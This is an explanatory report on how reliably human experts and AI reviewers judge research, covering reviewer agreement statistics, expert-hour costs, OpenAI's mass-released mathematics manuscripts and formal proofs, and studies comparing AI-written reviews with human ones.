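Bao and colleagues measured agreement between individual reviewers using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, most of them in computer science. They ranked pairs of papers from the same conference using one reviewer's score for each paper, then checked whether the scores from a second reviewer of each paper gave the same order. Excluding ties, the order matched 61.0% of the time. The true level of agreement is probably a little higher, because different people scored the two papers and a harsh reviewer may have received the better one.

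The reviewers of the FARS papers also disagreed often. Tang and colleagues compared the ratings of the 95 papers with two or three reviews. The highest and lowest ratings were identical for 28.4% of papers, two points (one step on the scale) apart for 47.4%, and four points apart for 20.0%. For the remaining 4.2%, one reviewer gave a 0 and another gave a 6.

Tang and colleagues conclude that this much disagreement is normal in machine learning. But the FARS reviewers agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Nearly three-quarters of all their ratings were a 2 or a 4, so many would have matched anyway. If the ratings had been drawn at random from the overall distribution, about 22% of papers would still have had identical ratings, and the average gap between the highest and lowest ratings would have been about 2.3 points, compared with the actual 2.0. The low agreement may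 be partly because papers from one system are similar in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

### How many reviewers does a reliable verdict take?

The NeurIPS experiments can also be used to estimate how reliable a single reviewer is. In 2021, the two committees' average scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.575 when authors first saw them. After several weeks in which authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers, the correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.586.

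The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from research on psychological tests, links the reliability of an average to the reliability of the individual scores in it. Reliability here means the correlation between two independent sets of scores for the same papers. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*₁, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

*r*ₖ = *k* × *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁)

Rearranging the formula gives the reliability of one reviewer:

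*r*₁ = *r*ₖ / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × *r*ₖ)

Suppose that each committee had four reviewers and that the correlation between committees was 0.58. Then

*r*₁ = 0.58 / (4 − 3 × 0.58) = 0.58 / 2.26 ≈ 0.26

The figure of four reviewers per committee is an assumption. Beygelzimer and colleagues state only that 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews when authors first saw the reviews. If each committee had three reviewers, one reviewer's reliability would be about 0.32. The table shows what each assumption implies for panels of different sizes.

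| Reviewers on the panel | Reliability, if NeurIPS committees had four reviewers | Reliability, if they had three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

A common target for test scores is a reliability of 0.8. Reaching it would take about twelve reviewers under the first assumption and nine under the second, compared with the usual three or four. Each extra reviewer raises reliability by less than the one before.

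The formula assumes that reviewers are interchangeable, that their errors are independent, and that the papers vary in quality as much as NeurIPS submissions do. In a collection that varies less in quality, such as the output of one AI system, a single reviewer's reliability would be lower, and a panel would need more members to reach the same target.

Other data give similar estimates. If scores follow a bell curve and two reviewers' scores have a correlation of *r*, the chance that they rank two papers in the same order is

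agreement = ½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

By this formula, the 61.0% agreement that Bao and colleagues found corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. In the 2014 experiment, the committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. If each committee had three reviewers, that implies a correlation of about 0.29 between individual reviewers. Some pairs of experts agree more closely, such as the two who scored proposals for *IdeaScientist*, whose scores had a correlation of 0.56.

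Cortes and Lawrence estimated a higher reliability using a statistical model of the 2014 scores. The model treats each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Shared quality and personal opinion accounted for almost equal amounts of variation (1.28 and 1.27). The reliability of one reviewer's score, corrected for harshness, would therefore be about 0.50.

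That estimate is probably too high. If it were right, the average scores from two groups of three reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence also used their model to simulate the conference, and the simulated second committee accepted about 62% of the papers that the first had accepted. In both real experiments, the second committee accepted about half, possibly because reviewers on the same committee influence one another, so the estimate of shared quality includes some agreement that exists only within that committee.

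### Can experts predict which idea will work?

Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong, so testing their accuracy requires questions with known answers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave researchers in language processing descriptions of a goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and asked them to predict which method had done better on a set of standard tests. The answers came from published papers, but the descriptions left out the results.

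Twenty-five researchers took part, five for each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely about it. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair of ideas. The majority vote of the five experts was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, about the same as chance. Wen and colleagues also used the results to pick the most accurate expert on each topic, and even those five were right only 60.0% of the time.

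On average, an expert's answer matched the majority vote 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to reviewer agreement at NeurIPS. This figure overstates how much the experts agreed with one another, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time.

A language model did better on the same 45 pairs, getting 64.4% correct. Wen and colleagues had trained this model, a version of GPT-4.1, on 6,000 other pairs, and it could also search for earlier papers. On the full test of 1,585 pairs from several areas of AI, it got 77.0% correct, compared with about 52% for the same model without the training. The descriptions therefore seem to contain some useful clues that the experts didn't benefit from.

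The model got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22, but this comparison has several limits. A gap of seven pairs could be due to chance. Someone tossing a coin would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time. The experts also had only a short description and a few minutes, whereas a researcher choosing a project can read the literature and run a small trial.

The published results may also be biased, because a typical paper compares a new method with older ones and authors seldom publish a method that loses. A model could therefore learn what winning methods look like in papers without learning what makes a method work. Wen and colleagues tested for several such shortcuts. They found that the model's accuracy depended little on which idea was newer, but that the model slightly favoured ideas with longer descriptions.

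The model was also tested on unpublished projects in which researchers had carried out human and AI ideas about prompting. It predicted whether each idea would beat a standard method and was right for 63.6% of 33 pairs. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the model can judge new ideas.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested the same skill with pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, leaving out pairs with nearly equal scores. GPT-5 chose the better idea 61.1% of the time without special training, and a much smaller model reached 77.1% after training on such pairs. These results strengthen the case that outcomes are partly predictable from a description of the idea, but the estimate of how well experts predict them still rests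 on 45 pairs.

The poor result for experts fits the execution study, where a proposal's review scores were almost unrelated to the finished project's scores. Both studies concern predictions made before anyone has run an experiment. An expert who can see the results, code and logs has a different task and may do it much better.

### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the 2014 reviewers had given higher scores to the papers that proved influential. Seven years after the conference, they looked up how often other papers had cited each submission. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the result. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.051, which is not statistically significant.

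They then searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680 online, many in other respected conferences and journals. Among these, the correlation was weak (0.22) but statistically significant. Only two of the accepted papers had more citations than the most cited rejected paper. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

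Part of this contrast would appear even if reviewers judged accepted and rejected papers equally well. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers corresponds to about 0.15 among accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers is 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so it is about two standard errors lower than the narrow range alone would explain.

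Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. They depend on fashion, the authors' reputation and whether a paper provides a tool that others need. Authors may have improved their rejected papers before publishing them elsewhere, so the citations may be to a better version than the one the reviewers read.

A reviewer's confidence predicted citations better than the score did, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clearly written papers both make reviewers more confident and attract more citations. The FARS reviewers were more confident when they disliked a paper, averaging 4.30 out of 5 for confidence when they rated a paper 0 and 3.46 when they rated it 6, on a confidence scale that starts at 1. That fits the view that weak papers are easier to recognise, although a confident reviewer can still be wrong.

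### Is disagreement just a difference of taste?

Two reviewers may disagree without either being mistaken. One may value a surprising idea while the other values careful experiments, and a conference may want both kinds of paper. Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing this subjectivity. Every committee will make some bad decisions, and they argue that it is better for these to vary than for every committee to reject the same kind of paper.

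There is good evidence that taste plays a large part in expert judgments of research quality. Beygelzimer and colleagues took papers on which two committees had disagreed, showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews, and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. The chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48% of responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. A separate survey at the same conference found that co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when ranking papers they had written together. Co-authors know their papers well, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from careless reading.

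But taste can't explain all of the disagreement. In some cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. Experts also did no better than chance on the questions that Wen and colleagues asked, which had right answers.

Even if reviewers differ only in taste, a single verdict is still not very reliable, because it depends heavily on who reviewed the paper. The paper by Sakana's system that scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold had three reviewers. Three others might have rejected it, and might have accepted one of the two papers that failed.

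### What averages can establish

Averages over many papers are much more reliable than judgments of single papers, because generous and harsh reviews largely cancel out. The FARS papers, for example, had an average rating of 3.17 across 282 reviews, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the reviews were independent, the standard error of the average would be about 0.1. They aren't fully independent, because 55 people wrote them, but even if each person's reviews counted as one, the standard error would be about 0.24 and the average would still be far below the acceptance threshold of 6.

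By contrast, a 6 from one FARS reviewer reveals little about the paper that received it. If one reviewer's reliability is about 0.3, the best guess for the average rating that other reviewers would give is

3.17 + 0.3 × (6 − 3.17) ≈ 4.0

Most of the FARS papers that averaged a 6 had only one reviewer, so their averages would probably have fallen with more reviews.

The best way to use a fixed number of reviews therefore depends on what researchers want to measure. With 120 reviews and a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26, they could judge individual papers by sending ten papers to twelve reviewers each. To estimate the average quality of a system's output, they would do better to send 120 papers to one reviewer each, which would roughly halve the standard error of the average. The same reasoning applies to blind, randomised comparisons between human and AI work.

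Averaging reviewers' scores reduces only the errors that differ between reviewers. If most experts overrate vague but ambitious plans, the average will overrate them too, even with more experts.

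## How much expert time does the judging take, and can it keep up?

More reviewers make a verdict more reliable, but they also use more expert time. That time can be measured in expert-hours, which are hours of work by researchers qualified to judge the subject. Reviewing an idea in the ideation study took a little over one expert-hour in total, while carrying out an idea and reviewing the result took more than a hundred.

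### Hours, pay and recruitment

The table includes one study of a related task. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A dagger (†) marks figures calculated from the researchers' counts and averages. Kirgis and colleagues say only that grading takes experts "days", so their row assumes two eight-hour days per paper.

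| Study | What the experts did | Expert-hours | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation study | Wrote 49 proposals | 270† | 5.5 hours per proposal |
| Ideation study | Wrote 298 reviews, averaging 31.7 minutes | 157† | 1.2 hours† per distinct idea |
| Execution study | Carried out 43 ideas | 4,390† | 102 hours† per idea |
| Execution study | Wrote 181 reviews, averaging 52.5 minutes | 158† | 3.7 hours† per project |
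| Bao and colleagues | 6,749 scientists rated AI hypotheses, averaging 15 minutes each | 1,690† | 3 minutes† per hypothesis |
| Kim and colleagues | Rated 2,960 criticisms | 469 | 5.7 hours† per paper |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Graded two papers | 32† | 16 hours per paper (assumed) |

Executing and reviewing each idea took about 106 expert-hours in total, almost 90 times as long as reviewing a proposal, and nearly all of that time went into doing the research. By contrast, scientists in a survey by Bao and colleagues spent about three minutes on each hypothesis, which was short and concerned a problem they already knew. Bao and colleagues still discarded 22.1% of the responses as low quality.

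In their ideation study, Si and colleagues paid reviewers $25 per review, or about $47 an hour. Writers received $300, or about $55 an hour, and the five best-scoring ideas each earned a $1,000 bonus. In the execution study, reviewers received $50 per review. The people who carried out the ideas earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, or about $26 an hour in all. They could also keep their projects, and several turned them into papers of their own. Fees, bonuses and wages came to about $27,000 for the ideation study and $123,000 for the execution study, excluding computing costs.

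Paying experts did not make them easy to recruit. For the ideation study, the team advertised on X and in a Slack channel with 1,426 language-processing researchers, and at a conference they handed out name cards and wore T-shirts with a sign-up link. They describe the project as "year-long and high-cost", although writers had only ten days and reviewers a week. In the execution study, which allowed three months, about a third of those who started did not finish. Bao and colleagues asked for much less time, but only about 6% of the scientists they emailed took part.

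### One system's output and its reviewers

FARS wrote papers much faster than its developers could get people to review them. Its 166 papers took 417 hours, or about two and a half hours each. Tang and colleagues put the total cost at about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper, including the use of a GPU cluster.

Their call for volunteer reviewers attracted 583 applications, 503 of them from people who had reviewed before. The team chose 88 and asked each to review five to ten papers, but only 55 submitted any reviews. Each paper could have up to three reviews, and the volunteers wrote 282 of a possible 498. Twenty-six papers got no reviews, and another 45 got only one. Volunteers chose their own papers, so the 26 may have been the ones that looked least interesting, in which case the ratings slightly overstate the quality of the system's work.

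The review period lasted 23 days, compared with about 17 for the run. The next table gives calculated estimates of how much work a complete review would have taken at different depths. It uses the average review time from the execution study, whose reviewers also had access to code, and assumes that a full-time reviewer works 40 hours a week for the length of the run.

| How closely experts read each paper | Expert-hours for 166 papers | Full-time reviewers needed to keep up |
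|---|---|---|
| One review | 145 | 1.5 |
| Four reviews | 581 | 6 |
| Twelve reviews, for a fairly reliable verdict | 1,743 | 18 |
| Two days of grading by one specialist | 2,656 | 27 |

Four reviews per paper would take more person-hours than the hours FARS spent writing the papers, but six people working full time could share the work and keep up. At $50 per review, the reviews would cost $200 per paper, less than a fifth of what FARS spent producing it. Finding willing reviewers with the right knowledge is the harder problem. The FARS reviews may also have taken longer than estimated, because volunteers had to check each paper's claims against its logs and raw data.

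Six reviewers would not be enough if many such systems were running. At the same speed, one copy of FARS would write about 3,500 papers a year. Six copies would cost about $23 million a year and write nearly as many papers as the NeurIPS main track received in 2025.

### The load on conferences

Conferences were struggling with rising numbers of submissions before automated research systems existed. NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, more than 9,000 in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its organisers. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at over 30,000. The organisers' figure covers only the main track, and the higher one may include other tracks or incomplete submissions.

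Submissions grew by about 27% a year before 2021 and about 24% a year afterwards, according to the organisers' figures. If AI writing tools had caused most of the recent increase, growth should have sped up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, unless other causes of growth weakened at the same time. AI may still have changed who submits and how good the papers are.

A conference can't reduce this work by accepting a smaller share of papers, since reviewers have to read a paper before anyone can reject it on its merits. Shan and colleagues calculate that the NeurIPS acceptance rate barely changed from year to year between 2021 and 2025, averaging 25.5%.

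Reviewers for ICLR 2026 wrote 76,139 reviews. At 52.5 minutes each, that is about 66,600 expert-hours, or roughly 35 years of full-time work for one person. The true total is probably higher, because the papers in the execution study were shorter than typical conference papers. Divided among 18,054 reviewers, the 66,600 hours come to less than four each, so the system can work as long as the number of willing reviewers grows with the number of papers. Kim and colleagues say it isn't keeping pace. They report that AAAI, another large conference, received 22,977 main-track submissions for its 2026 meeting and tried out AI reviews on all of them.

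Journals have long been slow too. Kim and colleagues cite a 2016 article that put the median time from submission to publication at 100 to 160 days for leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. An automated system could finish hundreds of papers in that time.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish them and set up procedures for revising papers. The advisory group had not endorsed the results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

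Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, so it claimed results on roughly 9% of them. They estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Even at $1,000, a result would cost less than a FARS paper.

For 42% of the results, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. More than 200 groups of results remain, and people still have to check those proofs by reading them or translate them into Lean.

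OpenAI made its first corrections within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts and revising 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody had time to read the rest so quickly.

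Outside mathematicians have mostly checked small parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said even going through the list of abstracts was overwhelming. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on Lance Fortnow's site, lists 188 papers in theoretical computer science and related subjects alone.

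Andrew Sutherland of MIT told reporters he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

Poor writing slows the checking. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the ones he saw, which he thought cited other people's work better.

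The release may also have made some experts less willing to help. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a show of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The company has promised to fund workshops and conferences where researchers can study the results, which might attract other experts.

### Does expert judgment limit the pace of research?

According to Kirgis and colleagues, many forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research by letting researchers hand whole projects to agents and then judge whether the results are useful. If the agents keep getting faster and the judging doesn't, the judging will eventually limit how fast the research can go.

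The execution study gives a rough idea of when that would happen. Reviewing took 158 of its roughly 4,550 expert-hours, or 3.5%. A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If *j* is the share of time spent on judging and everything else becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*j* + (1 − *j*) / *s*)

If expert review takes 3.5% of a project's time (*j* = 0.035) and automation makes the rest of the work 10 times as fast, the whole project becomes about 7.6 times as fast. If the rest becomes 100 times as fast, the project becomes about 22 times as fast, and review takes up 78% of the remaining time. Unless review also gets faster, the total speed-up can't exceed about 29.

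The calculation treats the hours as if one person worked through them in order. In practice, four reviewers can read a paper at the same time, and hundreds of papers can be under review at once. Adding reviewers would raise the limit, but only if enough qualified people exist. For shadow evaluations, only each paper's own authors can do the judging.

Delay is a separate problem. A review takes about an hour, but a conference decision takes about three months. Studies of AI research take even longer. For example, the execution study appeared in 2025 and tested ideas from a model released in June 2024. These delays limit what outsiders know about the latest systems more than they limit developers, who can try out a model's ideas without waiting for published results.

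Proposal scores predicted the execution study's results poorly. Spending an hour reviewing a proposal would therefore save time but could not replace the hundred hours of work needed to carry out the project.

#### Reading only the promising work

Experts don't need to review everything a system writes. Tang and colleagues submitted only a small subset of the FARS papers to a preprint site, after people had checked each of those papers for factual accuracy, real references and agreement with the code and logs. If a filter passed one paper in ten, reviewing each remaining paper twelve times would take about 175 expert-hours, less than a third of the time needed to review every paper four times.

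Filtering work before expert review only helps if the filter is good. When people do the filtering, as Sakana's team did before submitting to an ICLR workshop, that also takes expert time. If a language model does it instead, the time saved depends on how well the model's judgment matches an expert's. A filter can also throw out good work without anyone noticing, since nobody reads what it rejects.

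#### Formal proofs

A computer can check a formal proof, but it only confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in the code. A person still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Four days after the release of the 722 manuscripts, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the results with Lean proofs.

Earlier, in September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan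 Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anyone who studied the paper to understand the verified proof was therefore reading a different argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Checking the statement can still take far less work than checking the whole proof. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had partly solved another prize problem, about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version has about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists chosen by OpenAI checked that the Lean version matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They said they did not claim to fully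 understand the written proof. Formal checking let them accept the result in about two weeks, but other researchers will need to understand the proof before they can build on its methods.

New proofs have kept arriving. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which mathematical expressions a computer can calculate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof had passed three independently written checking programs, but there was no public record yet of a full check by human mathematicians.

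#### Measured results

Some research needs even less reading, because a program can score the outcome. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents to reduce seven unwanted behaviours in language models, and the agents made roughly 1,050 attempts. One expert review of each attempt, at 52.5 minutes per review, would have taken about 920 hours. Automatic tests scored the attempts instead, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next. An average search took 6.4 hours, so waiting even a day for an expert's opinion after each attempt would have made the searches many times slower.

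People still had to decide which behaviours mattered, choose tests to measure them, and interpret the winning scores, some of which were probably partly due to luck. But that work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of attempts, since choosing a test takes about as long for ten attempts as for a thousand.

The convenience of automatic scoring also affects what researchers study. Kirgis and colleagues' selective list of earlier work on automated AI research includes 12 projects in which a program or a language model scored the results and only three in which people did.

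Expert judgment therefore limits open-ended research much more than work with a measurable goal. How much it slows AI development overall depends on the mix of the two, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended. If most progress comes from improving results on well-defined measures, developers could speed up considerably before running short of expert reviewers. They would run short much sooner if progress depends more on choosing the right questions and recognising a failed approach.

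## How much of the judging can AI reviewers do?

By 2026, AI reviewers could criticise a paper about as usefully as a good human reviewer, for less than a dollar. Their scores are much less trustworthy than their criticism, especially for ideas and papers that another AI wrote. Different AI reviewers also tend to make the same points. They can already give an editor a useful extra opinion, but the evidence doesn't support letting them decide which AI-generated work experts should read.

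### The first language-model judges

In their 2024 ideation study, Si and colleagues also tested language models as judges. The best model agreed with the experts about which ideas were good or bad 53.3% of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another (56.1%). Neither figure is clearly better than guessing.

Sakana's researchers made a stronger claim about finished papers. Their Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of a paper under the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair and decides whether to accept it. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's and concluded that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. They relied mainly on balanced accuracy:

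balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects)

A reviewer that rejects everything would usually be right at a selective conference, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Yamada and colleagues used the agreement between the two NeurIPS 2021 committees as the human figure.

| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | AI reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | AI reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
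|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| All decisions that match | 73% | 65% | 63% |

The balanced accuracies are similar, but the AI reviewer is far more lenient. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and would normally accept 250. At the 2025 rates, the AI reviewer would pass about 208 of those 250 and 390 of the other 750. Experts would still have to read about 600 papers, and only 35% of them would be among the original 250. A second human committee would pass about 250 papers, and 48% of them would be among the original 250, but it would miss more than half of the papers in that group.

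The AI reviewer also did better on F1, a measure that combines the share of accepted papers it finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct. But F1 tends to be higher when a larger share of the sample was accepted. About 44% of the ICLR 2025 sample was accepted, compared with 23% at NeurIPS, so the two scores aren't comparable.

Nearly all the ICLR papers probably had human authors. Yamada and colleagues then used the same reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers improve as the underlying models do. That finding depends on the reviewer being as accurate on AI-written papers as on human ones, which the ICLR test didn't examine.

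### Rating the criticisms one by one

A matching decision doesn't show whether a review is useful to the authors, so Kim and colleagues had their 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms instead of whole verdicts. The 82 papers covered physics, biology, health and related fields, and nearly all came from *Nature Communications*. For each, the researchers had the original human reviews and the manuscript the reviewers had read.

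GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts. They could open the supplementary files and code, run programs, and search the web except for the publisher's sites. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewers of each paper.

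| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a statistically significantly larger share of its criticisms met all three standards. Claude and Gemini were not statistically distinguishable from the best human reviewer.

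However, a percentage favours short reviews, because a person who lists every small point lowers their own score. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. By the scientists' ratings, the top-rated humans made 544 criticisms that met all three standards and GPT-5.2 made 259, so the best human reviewer still gave about twice as many useful points. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be as good as or better than the top-rated human's 48.6% of the time.

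The scientists could probably tell which criticisms came from AI, because these followed a fixed format of claims and quotations. The models' training data may also have included some of the published papers or their public reviews. Every paper had eventually been published, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer can tell a good paper from a bad one.

### What AI reviewers notice and miss

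The AI reviewers were good at work that people tend to skip. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a physics paper with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had run. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and said that checking code takes too long to do regularly. Such checks could be especially useful for AI-written papers, whose worst faults are often in the code.

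The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to repeat the analysis, although experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep that material within the collaboration. AI reviewers also said information was missing when it was in the paper. Claude criticised an air pollution study for ignoring a known bias in its data, although the paper included an equation and several lines of text on correcting it.

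The AI reviewers also repeated one another. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism with every criticism from the paper's other reviewers, using a language model they had checked against human labels to find pairs that made the same point. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from two people. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer had criticised, but made only 46% of the human reviewer's criticisms.

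Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel brings in some new criticisms. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human equivalent, and scientists judged 82% of those correct. A second and third AI reviewer add far fewer new criticisms, and agreement among three AI reviewers is weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

Newer models were not clearly better reviewers. Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their test that replaces the scientists with a language model. On this version, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. A larger share of GPT-5.4's criticisms were good, but it made fewer criticisms and missed more of what the human reviewers had found.

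### AI reviews for a whole conference

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI system in the AAAI conference's 2026 trial wrote nearly 23,000 reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. OpenAI donated the computing credits. The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn. It used a program to test calculations and searched the web for related work, then criticised and revised its own draft.

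The organisers labelled the AI reviews clearly and did not replace any human reviewers. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Authors, reviewers and chairs could then fill in a survey rating their agreement with statements about individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2.

Across 5,834 responses, AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising points nobody had considered. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors of their own and make unhelpful suggestions.

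The respondents chose to take part, so they may have had stronger opinions than most. The lack of scores may also have helped the AI, because authors had less reason to resent a review that couldn't get their paper rejected. The AI's advantage was larger among authors than among reviewers and chairs, which fits this explanation.

Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The pilot therefore shows that many people found the reviews helpful, but not that the reviews improved the conference's decisions.

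### Harvard's paid reviewers

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University reported an even stronger result for AI. They run rapidPeer, a service that pays reviewers to comment on academics' drafts before submission. According to Inside Higher Ed, they compared each of 134 human reviews, covering 124 papers, with a review written by Claude Opus. The AI review won every comparison when GPT-5.5 was the judge. Three former journal editors preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

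The editors saw only ten pairs. If each editor judged all ten, 87% is 26 of 30 judgments, but these cover only ten human reviews. Even if the AI had won nine of the ten pairs, its true success rate could be between about 55% and nearly 100%. The perfect score came from a language model judging another language model's writing, and such judges sometimes prefer AI text that experts don't.

King said the two had expected to find a good case for human reviewing, so the result went against their interests. Their paper had not been peer-reviewed when Inside Higher Ed reported on it. Like the Nature-family study, it compared the quality of advice and didn't test whether the AI could choose which papers to publish.

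### Scoring AI-generated papers and ideas

AI reviewers do worse at rating the quality of AI-generated work. An automated reviewer gave the FARS papers an average of 5.00, while Tang and colleagues' human experts gave them 3.23. (The average across all the human reviews is 3.17, probably because the 3.23 figure weights each paper equally.) Gemini's scores at Agents4Science were similarly generous.

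*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that AI reviewers rank papers in the right order. On 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, but 0.49 with one another. With so few papers, the true correlation with human scores could be about 0.3, roughly the level for two individual human reviewers. The AI reviewers were also more generous, with an average score of 7.3 from GPT-5.1 and 6.1 from Claude, compared with 4.3 from people. An editor could correct for this generosity by subtracting a fixed amount, but only if the AI reviewer still ranked papers in the right order.

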